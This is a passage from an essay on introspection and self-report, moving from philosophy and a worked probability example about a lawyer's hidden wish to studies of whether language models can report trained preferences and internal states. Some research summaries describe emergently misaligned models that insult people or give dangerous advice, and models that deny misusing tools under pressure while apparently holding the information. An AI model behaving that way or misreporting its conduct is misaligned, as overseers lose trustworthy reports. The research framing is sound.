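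Dennett applies the same rule to scientists who introspect. A researcher can get ideas from her own experience, but he doesn't count her conviction as evidence that she is right until she has tested the idea on other people. By this standard, Ana's conviction isn't a finding, but it is a good reason to look through her old letters.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman objects that scientists who study consciousness do rely on what people tell them. David Chalmers suggests scientists should believe these reports unless they have a specific reason not to. Dennett challenged Chalmers to name an experiment that this policy allows and heterophenomenology forbids. Chalmers replied that both allow the same experiments but interpret the results differently.

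Ana's hearer already knows that she believes she had the wish, and he wants to know whether she did. Dennett's neutrality is a good way to begin an investigation, but the hearer will never get an answer if he stays neutral. Dennett accepts this, and says that his method is only the beginning of a science of consciousness.

### Checking the instrument

Goldman proposed treating introspection like any other instrument, by finding out when it works and what it is accurate about. He calls this the problem of calibration. According to Pauen, Goldman doubts that anyone can validate introspective reports, whereas the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks it is possible. In *Data from Introspective Reports* (2003), Piccinini rejects both scepticism and faith, since in everyday life we don't ignore what people say about their minds or believe all of it. In *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology*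 (2010), he recommends keeping much of Dennett's method but giving up its neutrality about whether reports are true.

In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) explains how to check introspection by looking at tasks people would do worse if their introspection were poor. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by noticing whether the bird looks blurred. Someone in a restaurant chooses between a small pizza and a large one by noticing how hungry he feels. If he were usually wrong about that, he would often go home hungry or leave half the pizza. So people get regular feedback on this kind of introspection.

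The same examples show the limits of introspection's accuracy. People often leave a bite or want a little more, so they can evidently tell very hungry from slightly hungry, but not exactly how hungry they are. Spener thinks introspection is generally good at judgements of about this precision, such as "I have a headache" or "I like burritos", but doesn't think it can settle philosophers' disputes about how large the clear area of vision is.

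Spener's argument works only if people use introspection when they succeed. A man who always orders the medium pizza doesn't need to know how hungry he is, and she allows for such cases. Psychologists have also found that people overrate some of their abilities, such as giving eyewitness testimony and interviewing job applicants without regard to sex. We therefore have to check how well people do a task before we use their success at it as evidence.

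This gives some support to Ana's statement that she wants to leave, because if she has usually been glad to get the things she said she wanted, her hearer has reason to trust her about this one. But it gives almost none to her claim about a hidden wish at thirty-two. Her successes don't depend on knowing which wishes she used to hide from herself, and if she is wrong about one, she won't run into a problem that reveals the mistake.

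### Do experts deserve the last word?

If a psychologist had told Ana at thirty-two that she only thought she loved the law, she would have owed the psychologist no special deference, according to Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) in *Psychological elitism*. They define psychological elitism as the view that certain experts understand the hidden causes of people's judgements, while the people themselves do not. They give five reasons to doubt this view.

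One argument begins with the difficulty of choosing between theories. Psychologists can explain the same judgement by a hidden motive or by a way of processing information that involves no such motive. They can say that a person has deceived herself or that she is managing what others think of her. Experiments rarely rule out all but one theory, so an expert who picks one must be relying partly on something other than expertise.

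Mitchell and Tetlock's next reason is the most important for Ana. Experts say that introspection is unreliable, but their own explanation, which they reach indirectly, has to be better than hers. Mitchell and Tetlock accept that psychologists often have more rigorous ways of studying causes than other people do, but they doubt that these methods can cleanly separate conscious causes from unconscious ones.

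The third reason concerns claims that people act against their own interests. The psychologist John Jost argues that people often defend social arrangements that harm them and may fail to see what he calls their "objective social interest." Mitchell and Tetlock object that it isn't clear what this interest is or why an expert should decide it. Suppose a voter from a racial minority supports a candidate who opposes affirmative action, and says he wants a society in which race doesn't matter. An expert who calls his vote irrational may simply have different values.

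Fourth, experts sometimes treat their own beliefs about the facts as better than other people's without showing that they are. Some researchers have described people who reject their scores on the Implicit Association Test as defensive, although specialists disagree about what the test measures. Finally, Mitchell and Tetlock doubt that other scientists will catch these mistakes soon enough. A paper may have to convince only an editor and two reviewers, who may share its authors' politics.

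They recommend starting from "epistemic parity", which means giving equal consideration to an expert's explanation of someone's opinion and the person's own explanation. They say that evidence can then build up in favour of one side, and that psychologists can measure many things that predict behaviour well.

Jost and other researchers have a good reply to part of this. They don't need to know themselves better than other people do. Nisbett and Wilson could have been as blind to their own motives as their shoppers were, and the shoppers would still have chosen the stockings on the right more often. Random assignment and advance predictions help protect a result from the biases of the researcher who wants it. The shoppers' explanations had no such protection. Jost can add that a researcher's politics don't show that his results are wrong, and he has objected to such criticism as a personal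 attack. Mitchell and Tetlock answer that someone who explains other people's beliefs by hidden motives can't exempt his own. They are right, but a hidden motive would only be a reason to check his experiment more carefully, and critics would still have to find a mistake in it.

The reply is weaker when the experts claim to have found a hidden desire. The stockings experiment showed that position affected people's choices, but not that they unconsciously wanted things on the right. The reply is also weaker for questions about people's interests, because no experiment can show that Ana ought to value freedom over her father's approval.

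Both sides seem to support joint studies as the next step. In the title of a 2009 paper, Jost and several colleagues invited Tetlock and Mitchell to study implicit bias with friends, "adversaries" or anyone else. Mitchell and Tetlock recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree work on a study together. If they agreed beforehand on what each theory predicts, either side would find it harder to explain the result away.

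Equal consideration means judging each explanation by its evidence rather than by the professional title of the person offering it. It doesn't mean giving each explanation a 50% chance of being true, because the evidence differs from case to case. Experimenters knew more than the shoppers about the effect of position, while people choosing homes knew more than observers about what they cared about. Ana now agrees with the psychologist about her hidden wish, which contradicts her view at thirty-two, and equal consideration doesn't settle which of her two views to believe.

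### What a weak test is worth

In the earlier example, Ana's unprompted report raised the probability of her hidden wish from 10% to 25%. Suppose her hearer now gets the result of a test she took at thirty-two. The test is positive for 70% of people who have such a wish (its sensitivity) and negative for 70% of those who don't (its specificity). These figures are invented, and probably generous. Suppose also that the test's errors are independent of the reports.

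If 200 lawyers make the same report as Ana and 25% of them had the wish, then 50 had it and 150 didn't. Of the 50 who had it, 35 test positive, as do 45 of the 150 who didn't. So 35 of the 80 positive results are correct, and a positive result raises the probability that Ana had the wish to about 44%. Of the 120 lawyers who test negative, 15 had the wish, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 13%.

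If her hearer will act on the claim only when it is more likely than not, he should not bother with this test. He would learn something from the result, but he won't act whether the probability stays at 25%, falls to 13% or rises to 44%. The test can change his decision only if the probability he requires is between 13% and 44%. To get him past 50%, a positive result would need a likelihood ratio above 3. If the test's sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would have to be above 75%.

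A second test could also give him enough evidence. If it was as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, two positive results would bring the probability to about 64%. If exhaustion made both tests wrong about the same people, the second would add little.

The fact that no experiment has found a desire counts against its existence only if someone has run an experiment that would probably have found it. The table shows how three tests would change the starting probability of 25%.

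| Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 44% | 13% |
| 95% | 70% | 51% | 2% |
| 20% | 95% | 57% | 22% |

The test with 95% sensitivity rarely misses the wish, so a negative result nearly rules it out. The test with 20% sensitivity usually misses the wish, so a negative result is only weak evidence against it, although a positive result is the best evidence in the table. The decoder of inner speech described earlier might be like this second test. If nobody has tested her, the probability stays at 25%.

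We don't know which row describes any real test of repressed desires, because researchers can't try a test on people already known to have such desires. So a sceptic can't treat a negative result as strong evidence against Ana without showing that the test would have detected her wish. Someone who believes her can't treat a positive result as strong evidence either, unless he knows how often the test is positive in people who have no such wish.

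### How sure is sure enough?

The cost of a mistake doesn't change how likely it is that Ana had the wish. It changes how likely the wish has to be before it makes sense to act on it. Let p be the probability that she had it. Someone who acts as if she did will be wrong with probability 1 − p, and someone who acts as if she didn't will be wrong with probability p. On average, acting on the claim is the cheaper choice when

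(1 − p) × cost of wrongly believing < p × cost of wrongly doubting

which is the same as

p > cost of wrongly believing / (cost of wrongly believing + cost of wrongly doubting)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. The costs in the next table are only illustrations.

| Decision | Cost of wrongly believing, compared with wrongly doubting | Threshold | Would the 70% test matter, starting from 25%? |
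|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tries an evening class in teaching | 1 to 9 | 10% | No, she should go either way |
| A therapist spends several sessions on the wish | 1 to 2 | 33% | Yes, if the result is positive |
| A civil court accepts that she had the wish | 1 to 1 | 50% | No |
| A criminal court accepts it | 10 to 1 | 91% | No |
| A scientist reports it as established | 19 to 1 | 95% | No |

When Ana is thinking privately, she can often try things out at little risk. If the class bores her, she has lost a few evenings, and if she enjoys it, she may have found a better career. It would be silly to wait for an experiment to confirm her wish first. Resigning would do her more harm if she were wrong, so she should want better evidence for that, mainly about what she wants now. Whether she wanted it at thirty-two matters only because a wish that has lasted for years may be less likely to pass.

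In therapy, the test could be worth paying for. Suppose that pursuing a wish she never had would waste £800 of sessions, and that ignoring a real one would cost her the equivalent of £1,600. Without the test, her therapist should leave the subject alone, at an average cost of £400 (25% of £1,600). With the test, he should pursue it only after a positive result. The average cost then falls to £300, of which £180 comes from pursuing a wish she never had and £120 from ignoring a real one, so the test is worth at most £100.

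This calculation leaves out the harm a therapist can do by suggesting the answer. If he tells Ana that she has always wanted to leave, she may come to want it, or may fall out with her father over something that never happened. He therefore needs much less evidence to ask her an open question about her work than to tell her what she has been hiding. He may be able to help her with her dread of Sundays without either of them knowing whether she repressed anything.

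Courts have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor, and whether an experimental test could change that decision depends on the other evidence. Suppose Ana's firm paid her a bonus that she must return if she already wanted to leave when she accepted it. The firm sues, using her own statement as evidence. In a cival case in England or the United States, it usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not. Her statement leaves the probability that she already wanted to leave at 25%, so the firm loses, and a positive test result would not raise the probability enough to change that. If the former colleague also testifies about the partnership deadlines, the probability rises to about 57% and the firm wins. A negative test result would then lower it to about 36%, and the firm would lose.

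Criminal courts demand more because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives the table's threshold of 91%. Courts don't calculate this way, but a prosecutor who relied on a hidden motive would need much more than a report and a weak test.

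A scientist, unlike a court, can wait. If she wrongly announces that a test detects repressed desires, other researchers may waste years on it and therapists may use it on patients. She usually loses only time by waiting, so she has good reason to set a high threshold. It would take five positive results in a row from tests like this one to raise the probability from 25% to above 95%, provided the tests' errors were independent. Giving Ana the same test five times would not be enough, because whatever caused an error once could cause it every time.

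She doesn't need to be 95% sure to publish Ana's case as a reason to investigate. A mistake would lead to one unsuccessful study, and a hypothesis with a 25% chance of being true may well be worth that risk. She should describe it as a hypothesis, and say what Ana reported and who, if anyone, had suggested it to her.

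## Can language models report preferences that training gave them?

Unlike with a lawyer, researchers can train a hidden preference into a language model and then ask the model what it prefers. They fine-tune the model on examples of choices that follow the preference but never describe it, then check how well the training worked by having the model make new choices. If the model describes the preference correctly, it can't be repeating a description from the fine-tuning examples.

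### From choices to a description

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained some models to take risks and others to avoid them. A risk-taking model might learn from examples in which someone turns down a small certain reward for a 50% chance of a large one. The researchers then asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an exchange in which they asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". The question gave no hint of the training, and the model could not look back at its earlier choices. Training models in both directions was a useful control, because models that called themselves risk-seeking regardless of their training would have been wrong half the time.

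Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure computer code and to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without using the word or letting the person guess what it is doing. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on other models. They kept each model's existing parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones in a single layer. The models described the trained behaviour in 100% of their answers about risk and 85% of their answers about code. For the game, they did so in 66% of answers when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

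The small size of this change may help explain how the reports arise. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that such training often has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to a model's activations. A pattern that pushed the model towards anything to do with risk would change both its choices and how it described itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this finding as a sign of an introspective mechanism, but the model might give the same answer without using any information specific to itself. One check is to ask it how risk-seeking other people are, because if it calls everyone risk-seeking, its answer about itself is not self-knowledge.

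Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they applied a risk pattern to a model and asked about its code, only about a fifth of its answers described the code as insecure. So the training did not seem to give the models a general ability to describe themselves.

Researchers can also be wrong about which preference they have trained into a model. A model that always picks a 50% chance of £200 over a certain £50 may have learned to like risk, or only to pick the bigger number. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that when researchers altered models' activations to make them take more risks, the effect on choices depended largely on cues about quantity. The activation patterns that changed the models' choices also differed from those that changed their self-reports.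 A model could therefore take risks for one reason and call itself risk-seeking for another. Its report would be true only by luck, and Hubacher Haerle would not count it as self-knowledge.

Models can also describe tendencies that training gave them as a side effect. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model broadly harmful, so that it insults people or gives dangerous advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the trivia training and to 0.39 after the code training. Their ratings of their own misalignment rose too, from about 0.04 to 0.62 and 0.36. When the researchers retrained them on correct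 answers or secure code, the models' self-ratings fell.

A model that has learned from the trivia data to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful just because that is the wrong answer. This doesn't explain the results for the models trained on code, although a model that has begun to write like a villain might describe itself as one for that reason alone. After retraining, the two smaller models also rated themselves much less harmful, but their behaviour remained fairly harmful.

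### A hundred characters with random tastes

A model could guess a simple answer like "risk-seeking" by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense about condos to guess his weights.

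Suppose the model has to choose a hotel for Prometheus. The numbers in this table are invented, and each attribute runs from 0, the lowest possible value, to 1, the highest.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Trained weight | Weight shown by choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 0.3 | 0.7 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Room size | 0.8 | 0.5 | −60 | −50 | 40 |
| Guest rating | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
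| Noise | 0.4 | 0.5 | −100 | −100 | −70 |
| Age of building | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40 | 30 | −10 |

Multiplying each attribute by its trained weight and adding the results gives −42 for hotel A and 8 for hotel B. The training example would therefore show Prometheus choosing B, although most travellers would prefer A on every attribute.

The model may not learn exactly these weights, so the researchers infer the weights it uses from its choices between new pairs of hotels, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. In separate conversations, where the model can't see those choices, they ask how heavily it weighs each attribute. They then compare the inferred weights with the reported ones (the last two columns). In this example, the model correctly reports that noise matters most and counts against a hotel. But it reports preferring large rooms and new buildings, when its choices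 favor small rooms and old buildings.

The correlation between the two columns is 0.53, close to what Plunkett and colleagues found before they gave the models any practice at reporting. A report this accurate can still mislead. The reported weights give hotel A a score of 60 and hotel B a score of 10, so someone relying on them would expect the model to choose A, but it would choose B.

The actual results were as follows.

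| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights and weights shown by choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights shown by choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, using reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports about new characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

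The third row is the main control. The original models had not seen any of the characters' choices, and their reports were almost unrelated to the planted weights. So the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what most people want.

For the fourth row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of good reports. When tested on the other half, whose weights they had not been given, the models reported more accurately than before. Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, though those people had no training in reporting.

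The last two rows concern characters whose choices were not in the fine-tuning examples, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had to rely on whatever preferences they already assigned to such a character, and training on reports helped here too. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for planted weights. A model might choose the cereal most people would like, and then report what most people like, without using any information about how it chose. The original models can't serve as a control because they would have the same common sense. Training on reports might only have taught the models to express common sense as numbers from −100 to 100.

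It is also debatable whether these preferences belong to the model or to the character it plays. An actor who has learned that his character hates noise can tell us so without revealing anything about himself. Still, the weights help cause the model's choices when it plays Macbeth, so they count as motives in the limited sense this report uses for models.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose for Macbeth may also have disposed the models to state the right weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they point out that a model could be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences rather than monitoring the process that produces a decision. People do this too. Ana may have long thought of herself as someone who avoids conflict, and say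 so without noticing anything about the argument she has just avoided.

A stored fact can be good evidence of a preference as long as it changes when the preference does. Researchers could test this by training a model to give Macbeth new preferences and checking whether its reports change to match. An observer doesn't need the reports if he can watch enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers learned the preference weights.

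### Why accurate reports can come late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that a model can learn to choose well long before it can report its preferences. They trained models from the Qwen3 family on the same kind of choices, gave them no examples of reports, and saved copies along the way. In an early copy of a large model, the preference weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with those it was trained to have, but only at about 0.25 with those it reported. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports had improved much more than its choices, although the training never rewarded accurate reports.

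To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at where the models stored the preferences. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. The researchers removed what training had added, a few layers at a time, and observed how the choices and reports changed. In the later copy, the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier, out of 64. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

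The researchers tested this idea on a smaller model, which chose well after ordinary training but did not report accurately. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Changing only later layers left the correlation between reports and choices around zero or negative. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between copies, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences. It doesn't explain why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the large model, and the researchers say they don't know.

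The delay may occur only in some models. In Google's Gemma 4 models, either the choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. But when a Gemma model did report accurately, its preferences were again in earlier layers.

Atkinson and colleagues call a model faithful if its reports match its choices. They also tested whether a faithful model uses the same information to choose and to report. They trained 32 pairs of models, with both models in a pair learning from the same new character's choices. One was built on the early copy and the other on the later copy, so both chose well but only the latter reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then scored the similarity of the two patterns, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the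 others 0.08.

They checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This suggests that their reports and choices largely depended on the same information, and that the match between them was not just luck.

The similarity scores could be used to test a model's reports without anyone having to understand them. If the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, about 70% of the faithful models and 12% of the others would score above 0.2. Such a score would have a likelihood ratio of about 6, twice the ratio we assumed for Ana's report. But the researchers had picked models that were clearly faithful or clearly not, and the test would probably do worse on cases in between. When they compared 100 characters within the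 early copy, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2. Atkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but don't come from what drives its choices.

### Preferences that nobody planted

Researchers taught all these preferences through many similar examples designed for that purpose. Tendencies that develop during ordinary training come from far more varied material, and they may depend on the situation in ways that five weights can't capture. A model that can report a planted preference may therefore be unable to report its other tendencies.

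Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurately twelve models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, report their own tendencies. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each of several school subjects, then asked the model how often it would do so. Across nine kinds of behaviour, the average correlation between models' predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

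Even this modest success did not reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers asked a model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better (0.35). The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. They also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

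These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues. A model can't infer Macbeth's random preference about ceilings from general knowledge of AI assistants, so accurate reports of it must depend on something the model learned from his choices. Blandfort and Pawar also asked a different kind of question. To say how often it would give in to a user, a model has to sum up its behaviour over many conversations, whereas Macbeth's weights are the same for every pair of condos.

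Training that improves one kind of report may not improve another. Blandfort and Pawar trained a Llama model to predict features of its next answer, such as the second word, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. But the correlation between its reports of its broader tendencies and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. When they trained models on records of the models' own past behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so some of the models partly described how they used to behave rather than how they behaved now.

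None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. A route planner that weighs tolls against travel time could accurately display both weights on request, but this would not be evidence that it has feelings about tolls. Accurate reports of weights show that information about the weights reached the output. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models are conscious of their preferences.

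### Preferences that a model can't report

The early copy in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to report the preferences that steered its choices. Some of the smaller models did worse. Their choices followed the trained weights closely, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices, so a model that chose quiet hotels might report a liking for noise. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

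If the researchers' explanation is right, the model failed to report the preferences because of where it stored them. This is more like a person with a strong need for company who has never put it into words, as in McClelland's theory of two systems of motivation, than like repression. It is not repression because nothing about the preferences was threatening.

In one training run, Atkinson and colleagues also let the saved copies write out their reasoning before answering, and even the early copies then reported their preferences fairly accurately. The researchers don't say why this helped. The model may have considered particular hotels in its reasoning and inferred the preference from its reactions, much as Lawlor's Katherine tries out images of another child. If so, a model that fails to state a preference immediately might still be able to work it out.

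Blandfort and Pawar found something that looks more like repression. One of their tests measures whether models misuse tools under pressure. When asked how often they would do this, the models almost always answered "never", but their answers about AI agents in general varied more and were a better guide to their own behaviour. Similarly, a person might accurately describe what "people in my position" do but deny doing it herself. Blandfort and Pawar think safety training suppresses the first-person answers, but they can't fully tell whether a model lacks the information or withholds it. If it withholds the information, it is more like Ana hiding her wish from her colleagues than hiding it from herself.

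Researchers could test for something closer to repression by training a model to have two equally strong preferences, then training it to condemn one of them and checking that its choices still followed both. If its reports became less accurate only for the condemned preference, and stayed inaccurate when it reasoned first, the condemnation would be keeping that preference out of its reports. This still would not show that the model felt threatened, or that the same thing happens in people.

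The experiments show that Ana's story is possible in at least one kind of system. The early copy of the model chose according to preferences that it reported badly. After more practice at choosing, the later copy could report them, although nobody had told it what they were. Researchers can check that the preferences came before the ability to report them well by loading the early copy and watching it choose, which they can't do with Ana as she was at thirty-two.

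## Do language models' reports draw on their internal states?

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal state. A chat assistant will say that it is a language model, for example, because its developers trained it to say so. It can also work out facts about itself from the wording of a question, what it has already written, or descriptions of language models in its training text. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with the point that a report of an internal state can be accurate even if it doesn't depend on that state.

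Suppose assistants in a model's training text usually say they want to be helpful, and the model says the same for that reason. If its developers retrained it to flatter people, it might keep saying this, so its report would not be evidence of its motive.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Nisbett and Wilson required people's explanations to be more accurate than an observer's before counting them as evidence of awareness. Researchers have applied the same test to models. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and fine-tuned other models to predict those same responses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the first group predicted their own responses better than the other models could, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access.

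In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and found none. They argued that models predict each other better the more alike they are, so a model would predict itself best even without privileged access.

To show privileged access, a model would have to predict its own answers better than a near-twin does, where a near-twin is a model trained on the same text from a different random starting point. In an invented example, model A predicts its own answers correctly 70% of the time, an unrelated model B predicts them correctly 55% of the time, and A's near-twin also predicts them correctly 70% of the time. The twin can't read A's activations, so A's advantage over B must come from something that A and the twin have in common, not from privileged access.

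The two studies may also have reached different results because Binder's models had been trained to predict their own responses and Song's had not. The studies also used different questions. A model can answer "what would you say to this?" by working out its reply internally and then describing it. Singh and colleagues point out that this self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but doesn't require it to represent anything about its own states. A question about grammar leaves less room for an advantage, because similar models have learned much the same grammar.

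People simulate themselves too, as Ana does when she imagines a working day with no law in it. She may learn something about her choices that her husband doesn't know, but not why she would make them.

In another 2025 paper, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. A model introspects only if the way it learns about itself is more reliable than any method that uses no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. The limit on computation rules out comparisons with an outsider who runs the model many times, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

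### Answers that the question gives away

Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes at introspection fail this kind of test. In one experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues had a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". For each sentence, they calculated a number from the model's activations. They sorted the sentences into two groups by this number, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, as if it could read its own activations.

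But the number largely reflected whether the sentence described something unethical, so the model could have succeeded by judging the sentences. Singh and colleagues scrambled the ethical labels before deriving the number, which broke its connection with meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. The original result can therefore be explained without introspection. This doesn't prove that the model can't introspect, since people can't report arbitrary combinations of their brain signals either.

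In another experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly their activations favoured the true answer and the false one. The models then had to predict which of three levels each measurement fell into. Singh and colleagues tested a simple classifier on the same task, using only the model's initial encodings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier did at least as well as the models. In one version, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Google's Gemma 3. For a similar reason, the observers who guessed how a job applicant's grades would affect judgements of her intelligence did as well as the people making those judgements.

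### Putting a concept into a running model

Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the activation pattern for "dust", he sends a model the request "Tell me about dust" and records its activations just before it replies. He then subtracts its average activations for many other words, which should leave a pattern that mostly represents dust.

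Next, he tells the model that he may inject a "thought" into its activations, and asks whether it notices one and, if so, what the thought is about. On some trials, he adds the dust pattern at one layer while the model processes and answers the question, and on others he adds nothing. The text is the same in both cases, so the model can't use it to tell whether the pattern was added.

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a report introspective.

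| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true. | A model claims knowledge that it lacks. |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state changed. | A model correctly names its type of network because training taught it the name. |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. | A model writes three sentences about dust, reads them and concludes that dust is on its mind. |
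| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. | A model begins "I am thinking about", and the injected pattern makes "dust" the likeliest next word. |

He knows what he injected, so he can check accuracy, and he can test grounding by comparing trials with and without the injection. For internality, he counts a success only if the model says it notices a thought before it mentions dust. He has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. A tendency to say "dust" wouldn't by itself make the model say yes when asked whether it notices an injected thought, so something in the model must respond to the pattern's presence. Injecting patterns also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which is evidence that the patterns don't just make it say yes to everything.

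With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. If the false alarm rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be less than 5%. So a successful report is probably at least six times as likely after an injection as without one, which makes it better evidence than Ana's report in our example. A denial is much weaker evidence, since it would lower a 50% prior probability of an injection only to about 44%. As Kriegel argued about fury, a faculty that usually misses a state can still be informative when it detects one.

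In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing any thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern had affected what it wrote but not its answer to the question. Stronger injections overwhelmed the model. After one of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Claude Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other Claude models did worse, and among them the more capable ones were not reliably better. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often claimed to notice thoughts when none had been injected. Models trained only to predict text correctly detected injected thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms. Later training seems to affect whether a model reports an injection, though perhaps partly by changing how willing it is to talk about itself. Lindsey ran these experiments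 before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for newer models.

The wording also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Explaining injections to the model seems to have worked like a therapist's question that helps people notice a real wish, because it brought out more true reports without producing false ones. It may also have encouraged embellishment. The models often described how an injected thought felt, and we can't tell from the experiment whether those descriptions were true.

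### Did the model mean to say that?

The experiment closest to reports of motives tested reports of intentions. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

But when he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant the word. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a pattern that didn't match the word, or injecting the matching one after the answer, did not have the same effect. So the model relied partly on its earlier activations when it said whether it had meant a word, and did not just judge whether the word suited the sentence.

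In the choice blindness experiments, most people accepted a photograph they had rejected and explained why they liked it. The model did better in that it usually disowned the word Lindsey had inserted into its response. But after he altered its activations, its explanations were no better than those people's. It could draw on a trace of what it had been about to say and still be wrong about the cause. Similarly, Ana might remember that she meant to let the partnership deadline pass but be wrong about why.

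### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection can show that a report depends on internal states. But they doubt that the models are detecting the injection itself, because an injection also puts a model into an unusual state, which it may be detecting instead. To test this, they added trials in which they changed only the prompt, repeatedly telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. A model that could recognise injections specifically should not report one on these trials.

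Gemma 3 failed this test. It reported an injection in 11% of the trials that had one, and in 49% of those where the researchers had changed only the prompt. It never reported one when they had changed nothing.

They also let models choose between three answers. The table shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B responded to one version of the question.

| What the researchers did | Model says "nothing" | Model says "injection" | Model says "prompt" |
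|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

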